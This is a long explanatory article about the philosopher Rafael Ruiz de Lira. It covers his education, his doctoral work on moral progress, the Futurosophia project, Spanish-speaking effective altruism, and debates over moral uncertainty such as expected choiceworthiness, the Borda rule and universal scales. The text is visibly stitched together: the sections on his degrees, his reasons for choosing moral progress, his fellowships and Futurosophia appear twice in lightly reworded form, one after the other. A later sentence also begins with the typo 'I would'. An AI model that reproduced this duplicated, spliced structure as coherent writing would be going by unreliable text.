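# Rafael Ruiz de Lira: education, philosophical work and role in effective altruism

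## Education, academic affiliations and work in effective altruism

Rafael Ruiz de Lira, who publishes as Rafael Ruiz, is a philosopher at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). He studies moral progress: what it would mean for a society to improve morally, what causes such improvement, and whether people can bring it about on purpose. He posts research notes and comments on the Effective Altruism Forum and writes a blog, The Moral Circle. In July 2026, he published an article in the journal *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*. He also founded Futurosophia, a project to promote effective altruism in Spanish. He is not an AI researcher and called himself "a layman on AI" in a forum comment.

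Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Many of its members also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. *The Long-Term Future*, an introductory article on the movement's website, gives the usual argument: far more people could live in the future than live today, so it may matter a great deal whether civilisation survives and whether those later lives go well.

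Ruiz's training is largely in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether they can be true and how anyone could know them. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, and moral anti-realists deny this. People on either side can accept utilitarianism, a theory about what to do that judges actions by how much well-being they produce. Ruiz leans towards total hedonistic utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of pleasure minus suffering.

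### Degrees and theses

Ruiz's first degree was a BA in philosophy from the University of the Republic of Uruguay, in Montevideo. According to his CV, he studied there from March 2015 to September 2018 and graduated summa cum laude (Ruiz de Lira, 2025). In his 60-page thesis, *The Epistemological Problems of Ethics*, he covered the debate between realists and anti-realists and defended constructivism, roughly the view that moral truths come from the reasoning of agents and do not exist apart from it. He also discussed evolutionary debunking arguments, which start from the idea that humans evolved their moral beliefs because those beliefs helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. If so, our holding them is poor evidence that they are correct.

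He was already publishing in Spanish as an undergraduate. *Ateísmo para mi madre* ("Atheism for my mother") came out in Montevideo in 2015, followed by articles on animal ethics (2016) and on how to teach philosophy (2017). In 2018 he published "The Refutation of Ethics through Biology" (translated title), after giving a colloquium talk with the same title at his university in October 2017. Between March and July 2018 he interned in UNESCO's bioethics and philosophy programme in Montevideo, where he drafted memorandums of understanding for more than 20 universities and public institutions.

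Ruiz then studied for an MA in Philosophy at King's College London from September 2019 to September 2020. The thesis dealt with moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct rather than about the facts. LSE's staff profile of Ruiz summarises the problem as one of exchange rates: someone who thinks that either Kantianism or utilitarianism might be right needs some way to trade off what the two theories value, and the theories themselves do not provide one.

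He then completed a one-year MA in Political Philosophy at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona in September 2021. His thesis, *Social Science and Moral Philosophy: Disagreement, Debunking, Calibration*, returned to the questions of the Montevideo thesis with more data. He used findings from social psychology and evolutionary anthropology to strengthen the arguments from moral disagreement and from debunking. According to LSE's description, much of the thesis concerned people in "WEIRD" societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and how such societies push their members' values towards impartiality and universalism. This finding is awkward for a utilitarian, because if the intuition that everyone's interests count equally is partly a product of particular societies, a theory built on it needs further support.

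Ruiz started his PhD at LSE in September 2022 and expected to finish in 2026. He is writing a monograph in three parts, on what moral and social progress are, which mechanisms drive them, and how to promote them. He has been a graduate teaching assistant on courses in the philosophy of economics, the philosophy of society, and morals and politics.

Ruiz had not finished his PhD by the summer of 2026. On 29 July, LSE still called him a PhD student in two notices, *Rafael Ruiz* (LSE, 2026), about his appearance on the podcast The Dissenter, and *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (LSE, 2026), about his journal article. Earlier that month, in a forum post also titled *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (Ruiz, 2026), he described the article as "basically half of Chapter 2" of his thesis and said that more papers would probably follow that year or the next. There has been no public notice since then that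 he has completed the doctorate.

### Why moral progress

The subject of Ruiz de Lira's PhD changed as he worked on it. In April 2022, Effective Thesis, an organisation that publishes student research, put his King's College thesis online with an interview, under the title *Moral Uncertainty and Value Incomparability*. In the interview he said he hoped to write a doctorate on moral progress across generations, by which he meant the "expanding circle", the idea associated with the philosopher Peter Singer that people come to extend moral concern to more and more beings. The 2026 article instead criticises the expanding circle as a general theory of progress. He already found the idea too limited to cover the whole field when he wrote the forum post *PhD on Moral Progress*, with three years of the doctorate still to go.

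In the same post, Ruiz discussed at length whether he should be working on moral progress at all. Effective altruists often compare problems by how much is at stake (importance), how far extra work would help (tractability) and how few people are already working on them (neglectedness). Ruiz wrote that he often asked himself whether his time would be better spent on a topic with more standing in the movement, such as population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. He also wondered whether he should leave academia for policy work or an effective altruist organisation. He conceded that research on moral progress is "not very time-efficient", because the concepts and the evidence are complicated, and he put the topic in the movement's top 30 priorities but not its top 10.

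His main argument for going ahead was that the topic was neglected. By his count there were about ten books on moral progress, most from the previous five years, whereas economists have written countless books on growth, a topic he thinks plays a similar role in their field. He also thought the research had a small chance of teaching people how to improve governments, social movements and other institutions, which would have enormous benefits for the long-term future.

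The other reasons were about him. He likes what the philosopher Eric Schliesser calls synthetic philosophy, which joins up the sciences to address big questions about human nature, and he finds narrow puzzles boring and says he is bad at them. He thought he had little to add to normative ethics, being "a boring utilitarian". LSE suited him because its philosophers work closely with social science. And he had lived half his life in Europe and half in Latin America, which he felt made him warier of mistaking local moral codes for universal ones. (He does not give his nationality in his CV or his profiles.)

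Most of this explains why Ruiz himself would pick the topic. The neglect argument is the one that should persuade other people, but it is weaker than it looks. A subject can have few books because nobody has tried or because those who try make little progress, and Ruiz concedes much of the second explanation when he says the work is slow. He also does not estimate the low probability on which the policy benefits depend. To his credit, he presents the section as a justification of his own choice, and he asks whether his years of reading, more than 15,000 pages, reflect expertise or the sunk cost fallacy.

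The Forethought Foundation, an effective altruism funder that supported academic research on how to do the most good, made Ruiz a Global Priorities Fellow in 2022 and 2023, with a £5,000 bursary each time. The foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows*, which announced the 2022 cohort, lists him among 37 fellows, mostly graduate students in economics and philosophy. The bursaries were modest and the foundation funded many topics, so his selection is only mild evidence that the field rated moral progress highly. Ruiz disclosed the funding in his forum post. The scheme later became part of the Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship, and there was no programme in 2024, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *The Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship*.

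Ruiz also attended the 10th Oxford Workshop for Global Priorities Research, where a talk by the economist Oded Galor on technology and the escape from subsistence living impressed him so much that he bought Galor's book the next day. In February 2024 he gave a talk at the Global Priorities Institute, "Moral Progress Beyond Moral Circle Expansion". Judging by the title, he presented the main idea of the 2026 article more than two years before it came out. That July, in *Moral Progress*, an essay for LSE aimed at a wider audience, Ruiz de Lira (2024) argued that moral progress had been a core commitment of the Enlightenment, had then become controversial, and was gaining ground again in a new form.

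### Futurosophia and the Spanish-speaking movement

Ruiz gives no dated account of how he came to effective altruism in his CV, his profiles or the Effective Thesis interview. The earliest dated sign of his involvement is the 2020 EA Student Summit, which he lists among the events he attended. He was at King's College London for most of that year, writing about moral uncertainty. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had just published a book on the topic. Ruiz may have found the movement through this work, or he may have chosen the topic because he already knew about the movement.

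Ruiz de Lira founded Futurosophia in July 2021, while finishing his degree in Barcelona, though he gives its location as Madrid. He describes it as a Spanish-speaking NGO and website about effective altruism, longtermism and existential risks, which could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. According to the Forethought Foundation's announcement, Futurosophia promoted careers as well as ideas. He wrote blog posts and opinion pieces on subjects including animal welfare, climate change, economic development, biological risks and the ethics of AI. He also did the administration, hiring and fundraising.

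Under the same heading he lists the conferences he went to, including EA Global in London in 2021, 2022 and 2023 and in San Francisco in 2022. He mentions no events that Futurosophia organised, and although he refers to hiring, he names no colleagues. He also gives no figures for readers, budget or articles, so it is hard to say how much the project achieved.

Ruiz's ambitions for Futurosophia seem to have shrunk once he was a doctoral student. In April 2022 he wanted to grow the organisation over the long term, alongside a career in philosophy and work for a think tank. In a forum profile from his time at LSE, he wrote that he ran it "when I have the time". His CV gives 2023 as the end date for this work, and by 2026 he had removed Futurosophia from his forum biography. The CV is better evidence that his active work stopped around 2023, because people often cut old projects from short biographies.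 Neither fact shows that the organisation or its website closed.

Ruiz started Futurosophia in July 2021, which was a good time for such a project. Brennan, in *EA Barcelona our first year of impact*, recalls that Madrid and Barcelona both had active groups around 2019, but neither lasted beyond 2020 as a formally coordinated group. A few people in Barcelona began to meet again in July 2021. That summer, Sandra Malagón and Laura González sought a grant to work professionally on building the Spanish-speaking community. Sevilla (2022), in *The Spanish-Speaking Effective Altruism community is awesome*, credits them with turning around previously fragmented efforts. By December 2022, the community had run 40 introductory fellowships and two camps, and its shared Slack workspace was seven times as active as in 2020.

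Jaime Sevilla, who directs the AI research organisation Epoch, names more than a dozen people and several projects in that post, but not Ruiz or Futurosophia. He warned readers that he had concentrated on the part of the community he knew. But EA Forum's *Effective altruism in Spanish*, a list of several dozen posts that runs to December 2025, also has none by Ruiz and none with Futurosophia in its title. Without an archive of events or a staff list to suggest otherwise, Futurosophia looks like a small project that depended mostly on its founder's writing.

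## Education, academic affiliations and work in effective altruism

Rafael Ruiz de Lira, who publishes as Rafael Ruiz, is a philosopher at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). He studies what would count as moral progress in a society, what causes it, and whether people can bring it about on purpose. He posts research notes and comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, and has a blog called The Moral Circle. In July 2026 he published an article in the journal *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*. He also founded Futurosophia, a project to promote effective altruism in Spanish. He is not an AI researcher, and called himself "a layman on AI" in a forum comment.

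Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Many of its members also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. *The Long-Term Future*, an introductory article on the movement's website, presents the usual argument that far more people could live in the future than live today, so it may matter a great deal whether civilisation survives and whether those later lives go well.

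Ruiz's training is largely in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether they can be true and how anyone could know them. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Moral anti-realists deny this, in several ways. Both realists and anti-realists can hold a theory about what to do, such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much well-being they produce. Ruiz leans towards total hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of pleasure minus suffering.

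### Degrees and theses

Ruiz's first degree was a BA in philosophy from the University of the Republic of Uruguay, in Montevideo. According to his CV, he studied there from March 2015 to September 2018 and graduated summa cum laude (Ruiz de Lira, 2025). His 60-page thesis, *The Epistemological Problems of Ethics*, covered the debate between realists and anti-realists and defended constructivism, roughly the view that moral truths come from agents' reasoning and do not exist independently of it. It also discussed evolutionary debunking arguments, which start from the idea that natural selection gave humans their moral beliefs because those beliefs helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. If so, our holding these beliefs is poor evidence that they are correct.

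He began publishing in Spanish as an undergraduate. *Ateísmo para mi madre* ("Atheism for my mother") came out in Montevideo in 2015, followed by articles on animal ethics (2016) and on how to teach philosophy (2017). A piece whose title translates as "The Refutation of Ethics through Biology" appeared in 2018, after a colloquium talk with the same title at his university in October 2017. Between March and July 2018 he interned in UNESCO's bioethics and philosophy programme in Montevideo, where he drafted memorandums of understanding for more than 20 universities and public institutions.

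Ruiz then studied for an MA in Philosophy at King's College London from September 2019 to September 2020. The thesis was about moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct rather than about the facts. In its profile of Ruiz, LSE describes the problem as one of exchange rates, because someone who thinks that either Kantianism or utilitarianism might be right needs a way to trade off what the two theories value, and there is no obvious common scale.

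He then spent a year on an MA in Political Philosophy at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, finishing in September 2021. In his thesis there, *Social Science and Moral Philosophy: Disagreement, Debunking, Calibration*, he returned to the questions of his Montevideo thesis with more data, using findings from social psychology and evolutionary anthropology to strengthen the arguments from moral disagreement and from debunking. LSE's profile highlights one strand, on how "WEIRD" societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) push their members' values towards impartiality and universalism. This finding is awkward for a utilitarian, because if the intuition that everyone's interests count equally is partly a product of particular societies, a theory that rests on it needs further support.

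Ruiz started his PhD at LSE in September 2022 and expected to finish in 2026. He planned a monograph in three parts, covering what moral and social progress are, which mechanisms drive them and how to promote them. He has been a graduate teaching assistant on courses in the philosophy of economics, the philosophy of society, and morals and politics.

LSE still called him a PhD student on 29 July 2026, in *Rafael Ruiz* (LSE, 2026), a notice about his appearance on the podcast The Dissenter, and in *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (LSE, 2026), which announced his journal article. In a forum post earlier that month, also titled *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (Ruiz, 2026), he described the article as "basically half of Chapter 2" of his thesis and said that more papers would probably follow that year or the next. There has been no public notice of a completed doctorate since 29 July.

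### Why moral progress

The subject of Ruiz de Lira's PhD changed as he worked on it. In April 2022 Effective Thesis, an organisation that publishes student research, put his King's College thesis online with an interview. Interviewed in *Moral Uncertainty and Value Incomparability*, he said he hoped to write a doctorate on moral progress across generations, by which he meant the "expanding circle", the philosopher Peter Singer's idea that people come to extend moral concern to more and more beings. In *PhD on Moral Progress*, a forum post he wrote with three years of the doctorate still to go, he already found the idea too limited to cover the whole field. The 2026 article criticises it as a general theory of progress.

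In the same post, Ruiz discussed at length whether he should be working on moral progress at all. Effective altruists often compare problems by how much is at stake (importance), how far extra work would help (tractability) and how few people are already working on them (neglectedness). Ruiz wrote that he often asked himself whether to switch to a topic with more standing in the movement, such as population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. He also wondered whether to leave academia for policy work or an effective altruist organisation. He conceded that research on moral progress is "not very time-efficient", because both the concepts and the evidence are complicated, and he ranked the topic among the movement's top 30 priorities but not its top 10.

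His main argument for going ahead was that the topic was neglected. By his count there were about ten books on moral progress, most of them from the previous five years, whereas economists have written countless books on growth, which he thinks plays a similar role in their field. He also thought there was a low probability that the research would teach people how to improve governments, social movements and other institutions, but that the long-term future would benefit enormously if it did.

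The other reasons were mostly about him. He likes what the philosopher Eric Schliesser calls synthetic philosophy, which draws on several fields to address big questions about human nature, and he finds narrow puzzles boring and says he is bad at them. He thought he had little to add to normative ethics, being "a boring utilitarian". LSE suited him because its philosophers work closely with social science. And he had lived half his life in Europe and half in Latin America, which he felt made him warier of mistaking local moral codes for universal ones. (He does not give his nationality in his CV or his profiles.)

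The neglect argument is the one that should persuade other people, but it is weaker than it looks. A subject can have few books because nobody has tried to write them or because those who try make little progress, and Ruiz largely concedes the second when he says the work is slow. The policy benefits also depend on a low probability that he does not estimate. To his credit, he presents the section as a justification of his own choice, and in the heading of the item about his years of reading, which cover more than 15,000 pages, he asks whether this is expertise or the sunk cost fallacy.

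The Forethought Foundation, an effective altruism funder that backed academic research on how to do the most good, made Ruiz a Global Priorities Fellow in both 2022 and 2023, with a bursary of £5,000 each time. *Global Priorities Fellows*, the foundation's announcement of the 2022 cohort, lists him as one of 37 fellows, mostly graduate students in economics and philosophy. The sums are modest and the fellows' topics varied widely, so the fellowships are only mild evidence that the field rated moral progress highly. Ruiz disclosed the funding in his forum post. The scheme later became part of a successor which, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *The Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship*, did not run in 2024.

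Ruiz also attended the 10th Oxford Workshop for Global Priorities Research, where a talk by the economist Oded Galor impressed him so much that he bought Galor's book the next day. In February 2024 he gave a talk called "Moral Progress Beyond Moral Circle Expansion" at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Judging by the title, he was presenting the main idea of the 2026 article more than two years before it came out. In July 2024 he made the case for the subject to a wider audience in *Moral Progress*, an essay for LSE. He argued that moral progress had been a core commitment of the Enlightenment, had then become controversial, and was gaining ground again in a new form (Ruiz de Lira, 2024).

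### Futurosophia and the Spanish-speaking movement

In his CV, profiles and Effective Thesis interview, Ruiz gives no dated account of how he came to effective altruism. The earliest dated evidence of his involvement is the EA Student Summit of 2020, which he lists among the events he attended. He spent most of that year at King's College London, writing about moral uncertainty. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, published a book on the topic in 2020. Ruiz's work on moral uncertainty may have led him to the movement, or he may have chosen the topic because he already knew the movement.

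Ruiz de Lira founded Futurosophia in July 2021, while finishing his degree in Barcelona, though he lists the organisation's location as Madrid. He describes it as a Spanish-speaking NGO and website about effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk (risks that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). According to the Forethought Foundation's announcement, it aimed to promote careers as well as ideas. He wrote blog posts and opinion pieces on many subjects, including animal welfare, climate change, economic development, biological risks and the ethics of AI. He also handled administration, hiring and fundraising.

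Under the same heading he lists the conferences he attended, including EA Global in London in 2021, 2022 and 2023 and in San Francisco in 2022. He mentions no events that Futurosophia itself organised. He refers to hiring but names no colleagues. He also gives no figures for readers, budget or articles, so it is hard to say how much the project achieved.

Ruiz's ambitions for Futurosophia seem to have shrunk once he was a doctoral student. In April 2022 he wanted to grow the organisation over the long term, alongside a career in philosophy and work for a think tank. In a forum profile from his time at LSE, he wrote that he ran it "when I have the time". The entry on his CV ends in 2023, and by 2026 he had removed Futurosophia from his forum biography. The CV date is the better evidence that his active work stopped around 2023, because people often cut old projects from short biographies.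 Neither fact shows that the organisation or its website closed.

Ruiz started Futurosophia at a good time, in July 2021, the same month that a few people in Barcelona began to meet again. Madrid and Barcelona had both had active groups around 2019, but according to Brennan in *EA Barcelona our first year of impact*, neither lasted beyond 2020 as a formally coordinated group. Also in the summer of 2021, Sandra Malagón and Laura González sought a grant to build the Spanish-speaking community professionally. Sevilla (2022), in *The Spanish-Speaking Effective Altruism community is awesome*, credits them with turning around what had been fragmented efforts. By December 2022 the community had run 40 introductory fellowships and two camps, and its shared Slack workspace was seven times as active as in 2020.

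Jaime Sevilla, who directed the research organisation Epoch, names more than a dozen people and several projects in that post, but not Ruiz or Futurosophia. Sevilla warned readers that he had concentrated on the part of the community he knew. But the EA Forum's *Effective altruism in Spanish*, a list of several dozen posts that runs to December 2025, has none by Ruiz and none with Futurosophia in the title. Without a staff list or record of events as evidence to the contrary, Futurosophia looks like a small project that depended mostly on its founder's writing.

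The groups that Sevilla does name mostly had a more specific purpose than Futurosophia, which was closer to a general magazine. Ayuda Efectiva, which Pablo Melchor founded, helps donors in Spain and Latin America give to effective charities. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales is a network of experts who try to build ties with Spanish-speaking governments over catastrophic risks. Tlön, which Stafforini directs, translates the movement's literature into several languages. Brennan reports that activity in the wider community fell in 2023, after several people on community-building grants stepped down. Ruiz's CV entry ends in the same year, but there is no sign of a connection, and a doctorate in London would be enough to explain it.

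Ruiz lists no talk in Spanish about effective altruism. The only talk he is likely to have given in Spanish, at a 2017 colloquium in Montevideo, was about ethics and biology. Anyone searching the forum for his Spanish writing may also find work by a different person, Simon Ruiz-Martinez, a lecturer and researcher at the Universidad Pontificia Bolivariana in Medellín, Colombia. In *¿Por qué escribir en español?* (January 2023), Ruiz-Martinez asked why the forum had fewer than five posts in Spanish and urged Latin American members to write original work about their own region as well as translating from English.

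## How to judge and act when moral truth is disputed

Anyone who claims that societies improve morally must answer the objection that there is no moral truth for them to improve towards. Ruiz replied to it in February 2024 in *Seven Philosophical Takes and Opinions*, the second forum post in his series on moral progress. He calls the objector the "Metaethical Skeptic", a label that covers moral nihilists, extreme relativists and error theorists. Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to state facts but are all false, like claims about who is a witch. They therefore deny that abolishing slavery was a moral improvement, though they may still be glad it happened.

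### The reply to the error theorist

Ruiz suggests asking error theorists what they care about, without trying to prove that moral truths exist. He expects most of them to name something like human welfare, the welfare of all sentient beings, or people's capabilities. None of these is mysterious, and error theorists already rely on them in daily life. He then argues that if you care about human welfare, you should call an increase in it moral progress.

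He thinks progress is a less suspect notion than moral truth, both metaphysically and as something we could know about. The post says little about why, but his earlier remarks on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *PhD on Moral Progress*, help explain it. Kitcher rejects what he calls the "Discovery View", on which moral inquiry uncovers final truths that already existed, and thinks inquiry advances by including people whom the dominant group used to ignore. Ruiz calls this "the right move" and compares it to driving with headlights, which show the next stretch of road but not the destination. To judge that one state is better than another, you need a standard of comparison, but you don't need to know what a perfect society would look like or whether the standard exists independently of us.

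Ruiz wants a theory of progress that anti-realists can accept, but that does not make him an anti-realist. Although he defended constructivism as an undergraduate, he does not commit to either realism or anti-realism in the 2024 post. In a comment there, he writes that a disputed conclusion in population ethics might be true, or might be "the optimal decision in some sense" for an anti-realist. Other writers share his aim. *The dynamics of moral progress*, for example, explains progress mainly by changes in social and economic conditions and does not presuppose moral realism.

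The conditional is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish much. If you care about roses, you should call a garden with more roses an improvement, but it doesn't follow that roses have moral value. An error theorist can be delighted that welfare has risen and still say that the word "moral" in "moral progress" adds nothing true. Ruiz would have persuaded them to use the phrase, but in a weaker sense than most people give it.

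Stokes (2017) sets four conditions for a theory of moral progress. It should let us judge that progress has happened, avoid relying on timeless truths that our beliefs come to match, allow us to revise those beliefs, and keep them binding on us. He thinks the pragmatist Richard Rorty meets the first three but leaves moral beliefs without "categorical force", meaning their claim to bind people whatever they happen to want. Ruiz's conditional seems open to the same complaint, because it binds only people who already have the right concerns.

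Ruiz concedes that his reply does not rule out an error theorist who wants more suffering and calls that progress. He is content to leave that part of the debate alone, adding that anyone who thinks creating pain is morally good needs to give an argument. That seems fair, since such people are rare. Ordinary disagreements are more of a problem. A slaveholder who cared only about the welfare of free people could accept the conditional and deny that abolition was progress. Someone who cares only about humans and someone who cares about all sentient beings will disagree about a century in which people grew richer and factory farming spread, and the conditional lets both be right. So the reply answers the claim that anti-realists cannot talk about progress at all, but it does little for people who care about different things, who would find a theory of moral progress most useful.

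### Expected choiceworthiness

In his thesis at King's College London, Ruiz had dealt with a related conflict within one person, who gives some credence to several moral theories and still has to act. The thesis starts from the usual assumption that a person can be 90% confident in one theory and 10% in another. This framework does not fit error theorists, who think every moral theory is false and so have no credence to divide among them. It may not fit realists easily either. Lukas Gloor argues in *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension* that a confident belief in realism does not go together with moral uncertainty, and proposes replacing the concept of moral uncertainty with clearer ones, such as having values that are not fully defined.

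The standard proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. A theory's choiceworthiness score for an option measures how strongly the theory favours it. For an option *a* and theories T₁ to Tₙ, the formula is:

EC(*a*) = C(T₁) × CW₁(*a*) + C(T₂) × CW₂(*a*) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(*a*)

C(T₁) is the person's credence in theory T₁, and CW₁(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of *a* according to T₁. The person should choose the option with the highest total.

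William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend this rule in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the standard book on the subject. They argue that we should treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. One objection is that moral truths, if there are any, are necessary, so it makes no sense to speak of the chance that a moral theory is true. They answer with the example of a bet that pays $1 if the 1000th digit of pi is a 7. That digit couldn't have been different either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for the bet.

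Suppose you have 0.9 credence in theory A, on which eating meat is better than abstaining by 1 unit, because you enjoy it and animals don't count. You have 0.1 credence in theory B, on which abstaining is better by *x* units. Eating meat then scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and abstaining scores 0.1 × *x*, so abstaining scores higher only if *x* is greater than 9. But *x* is the size of a wrong according to theory B, measured in theory A's units, and neither theory specifies its value. LSE describes this exchange-rate problem in its summary of the thesis.

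The formula has two requirements. First, each theory must imply how much better one option is than another, and some theories may not. According to *Moral Uncertainty*, Kant ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. Second, the theories must share a unit, so that a gap in one can be compared with a gap in another. Utilitarianism and a theory of rights may both imply a verdict on killing one person to save fifty, but there may be no answer to whether more is at stake under one theory than under the other.

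### The Borda rule and its critics

You could avoid needing an exchange rate between theories by using a voting method, the Borda rule. You rank the options under each theory, give each option a point for every option it beats, and weight the points by your credence in the theory. In the meat example, eating meat gets 0.9 points and abstaining gets 0.1. Eating meat would still win if it were a million times worse under theory B than abstaining is under theory A.

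This makes the rule look worse than it should, because MacAskill proposed it in his doctoral thesis for theories that only rank options and have no common unit, as he explains in the interview *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*. Theories A and B do more than rank options. If they share a unit, the book recommends maximising expected choiceworthiness. If they don't, it recommends rescaling them so that each has the same spread of scores. With only two options, though, rescaling gives both theories equal stakes, so meat wins again.

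In the note that accompanies his thesis online, Ruiz de Lira says that one of the main positions he was arguing against was MacAskill's use of voting rules, particularly the Borda rule. He says the thesis's main weakness was that it relied on other people's work to criticise this position. Much of the criticism came from the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who was publishing on the topic around the same time.

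One of Tarsney's objections is that the Borda rule implicitly turns rankings into quantities. Giving one point per place treats every step in a ranking as equally large, although the rule is meant for theories that don't define the size of the steps. The result also depends on which options are on the list, a problem that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss themselves. Suppose the choice is between a steak and a vegetarian meal, and the restaurant adds nine unappetising dishes with slightly less meat than the steak. Theory A ranks all nine below the vegetarian meal, and theory B ranks them between the vegetarian meal and the steak. The steak now scores 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 and the vegetarian meal scores 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 9.1, so adding the nine dishes changes the rule's recommendation from the steak to the vegetarian meal.

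Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* adds a more general objection. If your credences shift, rules that avoid comparing theories, including Borda, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory you believe in. Suppose that on Monday you lean towards theory A and face a choice with low stakes according to A and high stakes according to B. You side with A. On Tuesday you lean towards B and face a choice with low stakes according to B and high stakes according to A, so you side with B. According to both theories, the small gain from one choice is outweighed by the large loss from the other.

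All this strengthens the case for the common scale Ruiz wanted, but it doesn't show that such a scale exists. The unwelcome results of voting are no evidence that theory B contains an unstated fact about *x*.

### The universal scale account

The thesis defends the universal scale account. *Moral Uncertainty* defines such accounts as holding that there is a scale of choiceworthiness that is the same for all theories and independent of any particular one. In his CV, Ruiz de Lira describes the aim as bringing the values of different theories into a "unified meta-value". If there is such a scale, theories A and B disagree about where the wrongness of eating meat falls on it, just as two people can disagree about a temperature while both using Celsius.

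MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also defend a universal scale account, which differs from earlier ones. So Ruiz was closer to MacAskill on how comparison could work, though he disagreed with him about what to do when it fails.

The best support for such accounts comes from pairs of theories that agree on every ratio but differ in how much is at stake overall. In the book's example, Thomas used to think that human welfare was ten times as valuable as animal welfare and now thinks they are equally valuable. He might have concluded that human welfare matters less than he believed, or that animal welfare matters more. These two views rank all options alike, but they seem to be different, and someone who held the second would have more reason to be alarmed about farming. A common scale can explain this difference because it measures how much is at stake on each view.

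It also works when *x* is uncertain. Someone with 0.1 credence in theory B might put 0.08 on a version where *x* is 2 and 0.02 on a version where *x* is 100. Abstaining then scores 0.16 + 2 = 2.16, well above the 0.9 for meat, but almost all of the 2.16 comes from the less likely version. Critics call this swamping, because a theory with enormous stakes can dominate the decision even if you think it is probably false. The book accepts the result, on the grounds that a hypothesis with more at stake should count for more. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and nobody would have been justified in treating that outcome as less bad to keep it out of the calculation.

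I would be easy to read Tarsney as an ally here too, but his published views point the other way.

In *Intertheoretic value comparison*, Tarsney (2018) concludes that each general theory of comparison has apparently fatal flaws, and proposes comparing only moral theories that share enough principles to provide a common basis. In *Vive la différence*, Tarsney (2020) argues that moral theories differ in structure as well as content, and in more ways than the contrast between rankings and quantities captures, which makes comparison look even harder. Ruiz also borrowed formal work from Stefan Riedener, whose doctoral thesis, *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty* (2015), defends maximising expected value when you are uncertain what is valuable. Such work can show what a common scale would have to be like, but finding where a particular wrong falls on it is a separate task.

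In April 2022 Ruiz wrote that he still held roughly the same beliefs about moral uncertainty, but that a convincing and straightforward solution to the comparison problem was extremely difficult to develop, "if not impossible". He thought this might explain why some people were leaving the field.

In the same note he says that every rational agent who thinks consequentialism might be true should be vegan and protect the interests of future generations, because the alternative would be so harmful if consequentialism were true. His argument doesn't support so strong a claim. With a credence of 1 in 1,000 in theory B, abstaining is the better choice only if *x* is greater than 999, and Ruiz has just said that we may never have a good way to work out *x*. Consequentialism also implies that eating meat is wrong only if animals' interests count and abstaining makes a difference to them. A more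 careful claim would be that people with a moderate credence in a theory that gives serious weight to animal suffering have a strong reason to abstain, provided that the stakes are roughly comparable.

Later work has looked for the common scale in the decision-maker's desires. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggests asking how much you would desire an option if a given theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. One person's desires are at least easier to compare than two theories' values. But *x* is small for someone who would barely mind eating meat even if theory B were true, so the proposal may excuse indifferent people, as Ruiz's conditional does.

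### The precautionary rule of 2024

In a July 2024 LSE essay on moral progress, Ruiz de Lira imagines a policymaker who consults moral philosophers and comes away more confused than before. His advice, which needs no formula, is to look for overlap between theories. He argues that if many plausible theories say we are committing a moral atrocity, we should urgently try to stop. If even one plausible theory judges something deeply wrong, that should at least make us hesitate. And if several theories agree that we can achieve a large moral benefit with little sacrifice, we should do so.

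The model case is slavery, which he calls "morally overdetermined". If someone refuted every version of utilitarianism and Kantianism tomorrow, we would still have reasons from contractualism and virtue ethics to condemn it. He presents the rule as a heuristic that will sometimes fail, but hopes it will succeed more often.

He applies it to three issues:

- **Factory farming.** It causes immense suffering for small gains such as taste, and many theories condemn it. He would also end the use of animals for clothes and for testing cosmetics.
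- **Global inequality.** Many theories treat a person's place of birth as morally arbitrary, yet it largely determines their opportunities. He thinks this might justify global redistribution or much more open borders.
- **Future generations.** Many theories give some weight to people who will live later. At a minimum, policies should not benefit the present at great expense to the future.

Factory farming is the best fit, because the harm is large and the gain is small on almost any view that counts animals. The case on inequality is weaker, because someone can agree that birthplace is arbitrary and still deny that closed borders are an atrocity. Ruiz had noted in his February post that John Rawls, the best-known contractualist of the last century, resisted extending his theory of justice across nations. There is probably wide agreement on future generations, but only because the demand is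 modest, and disputes begin when someone has to say what counts as a great expense.

The rule also depends on how you count theories. *Moral Uncertainty* raises this problem for people who follow the theory they find most credible. Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival, and must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. Under her favourite theory, she should kill. Then she notices that her utilitarianism is really two slightly different theories, and that she has 30% credence in each. The rival is now her favourite, so she should not kill, although she has learned nothing new about killing. Under Ruiz's rule, splitting a theory can give it more influence instead of less, because dividing it into five variants turns one objection into "many".

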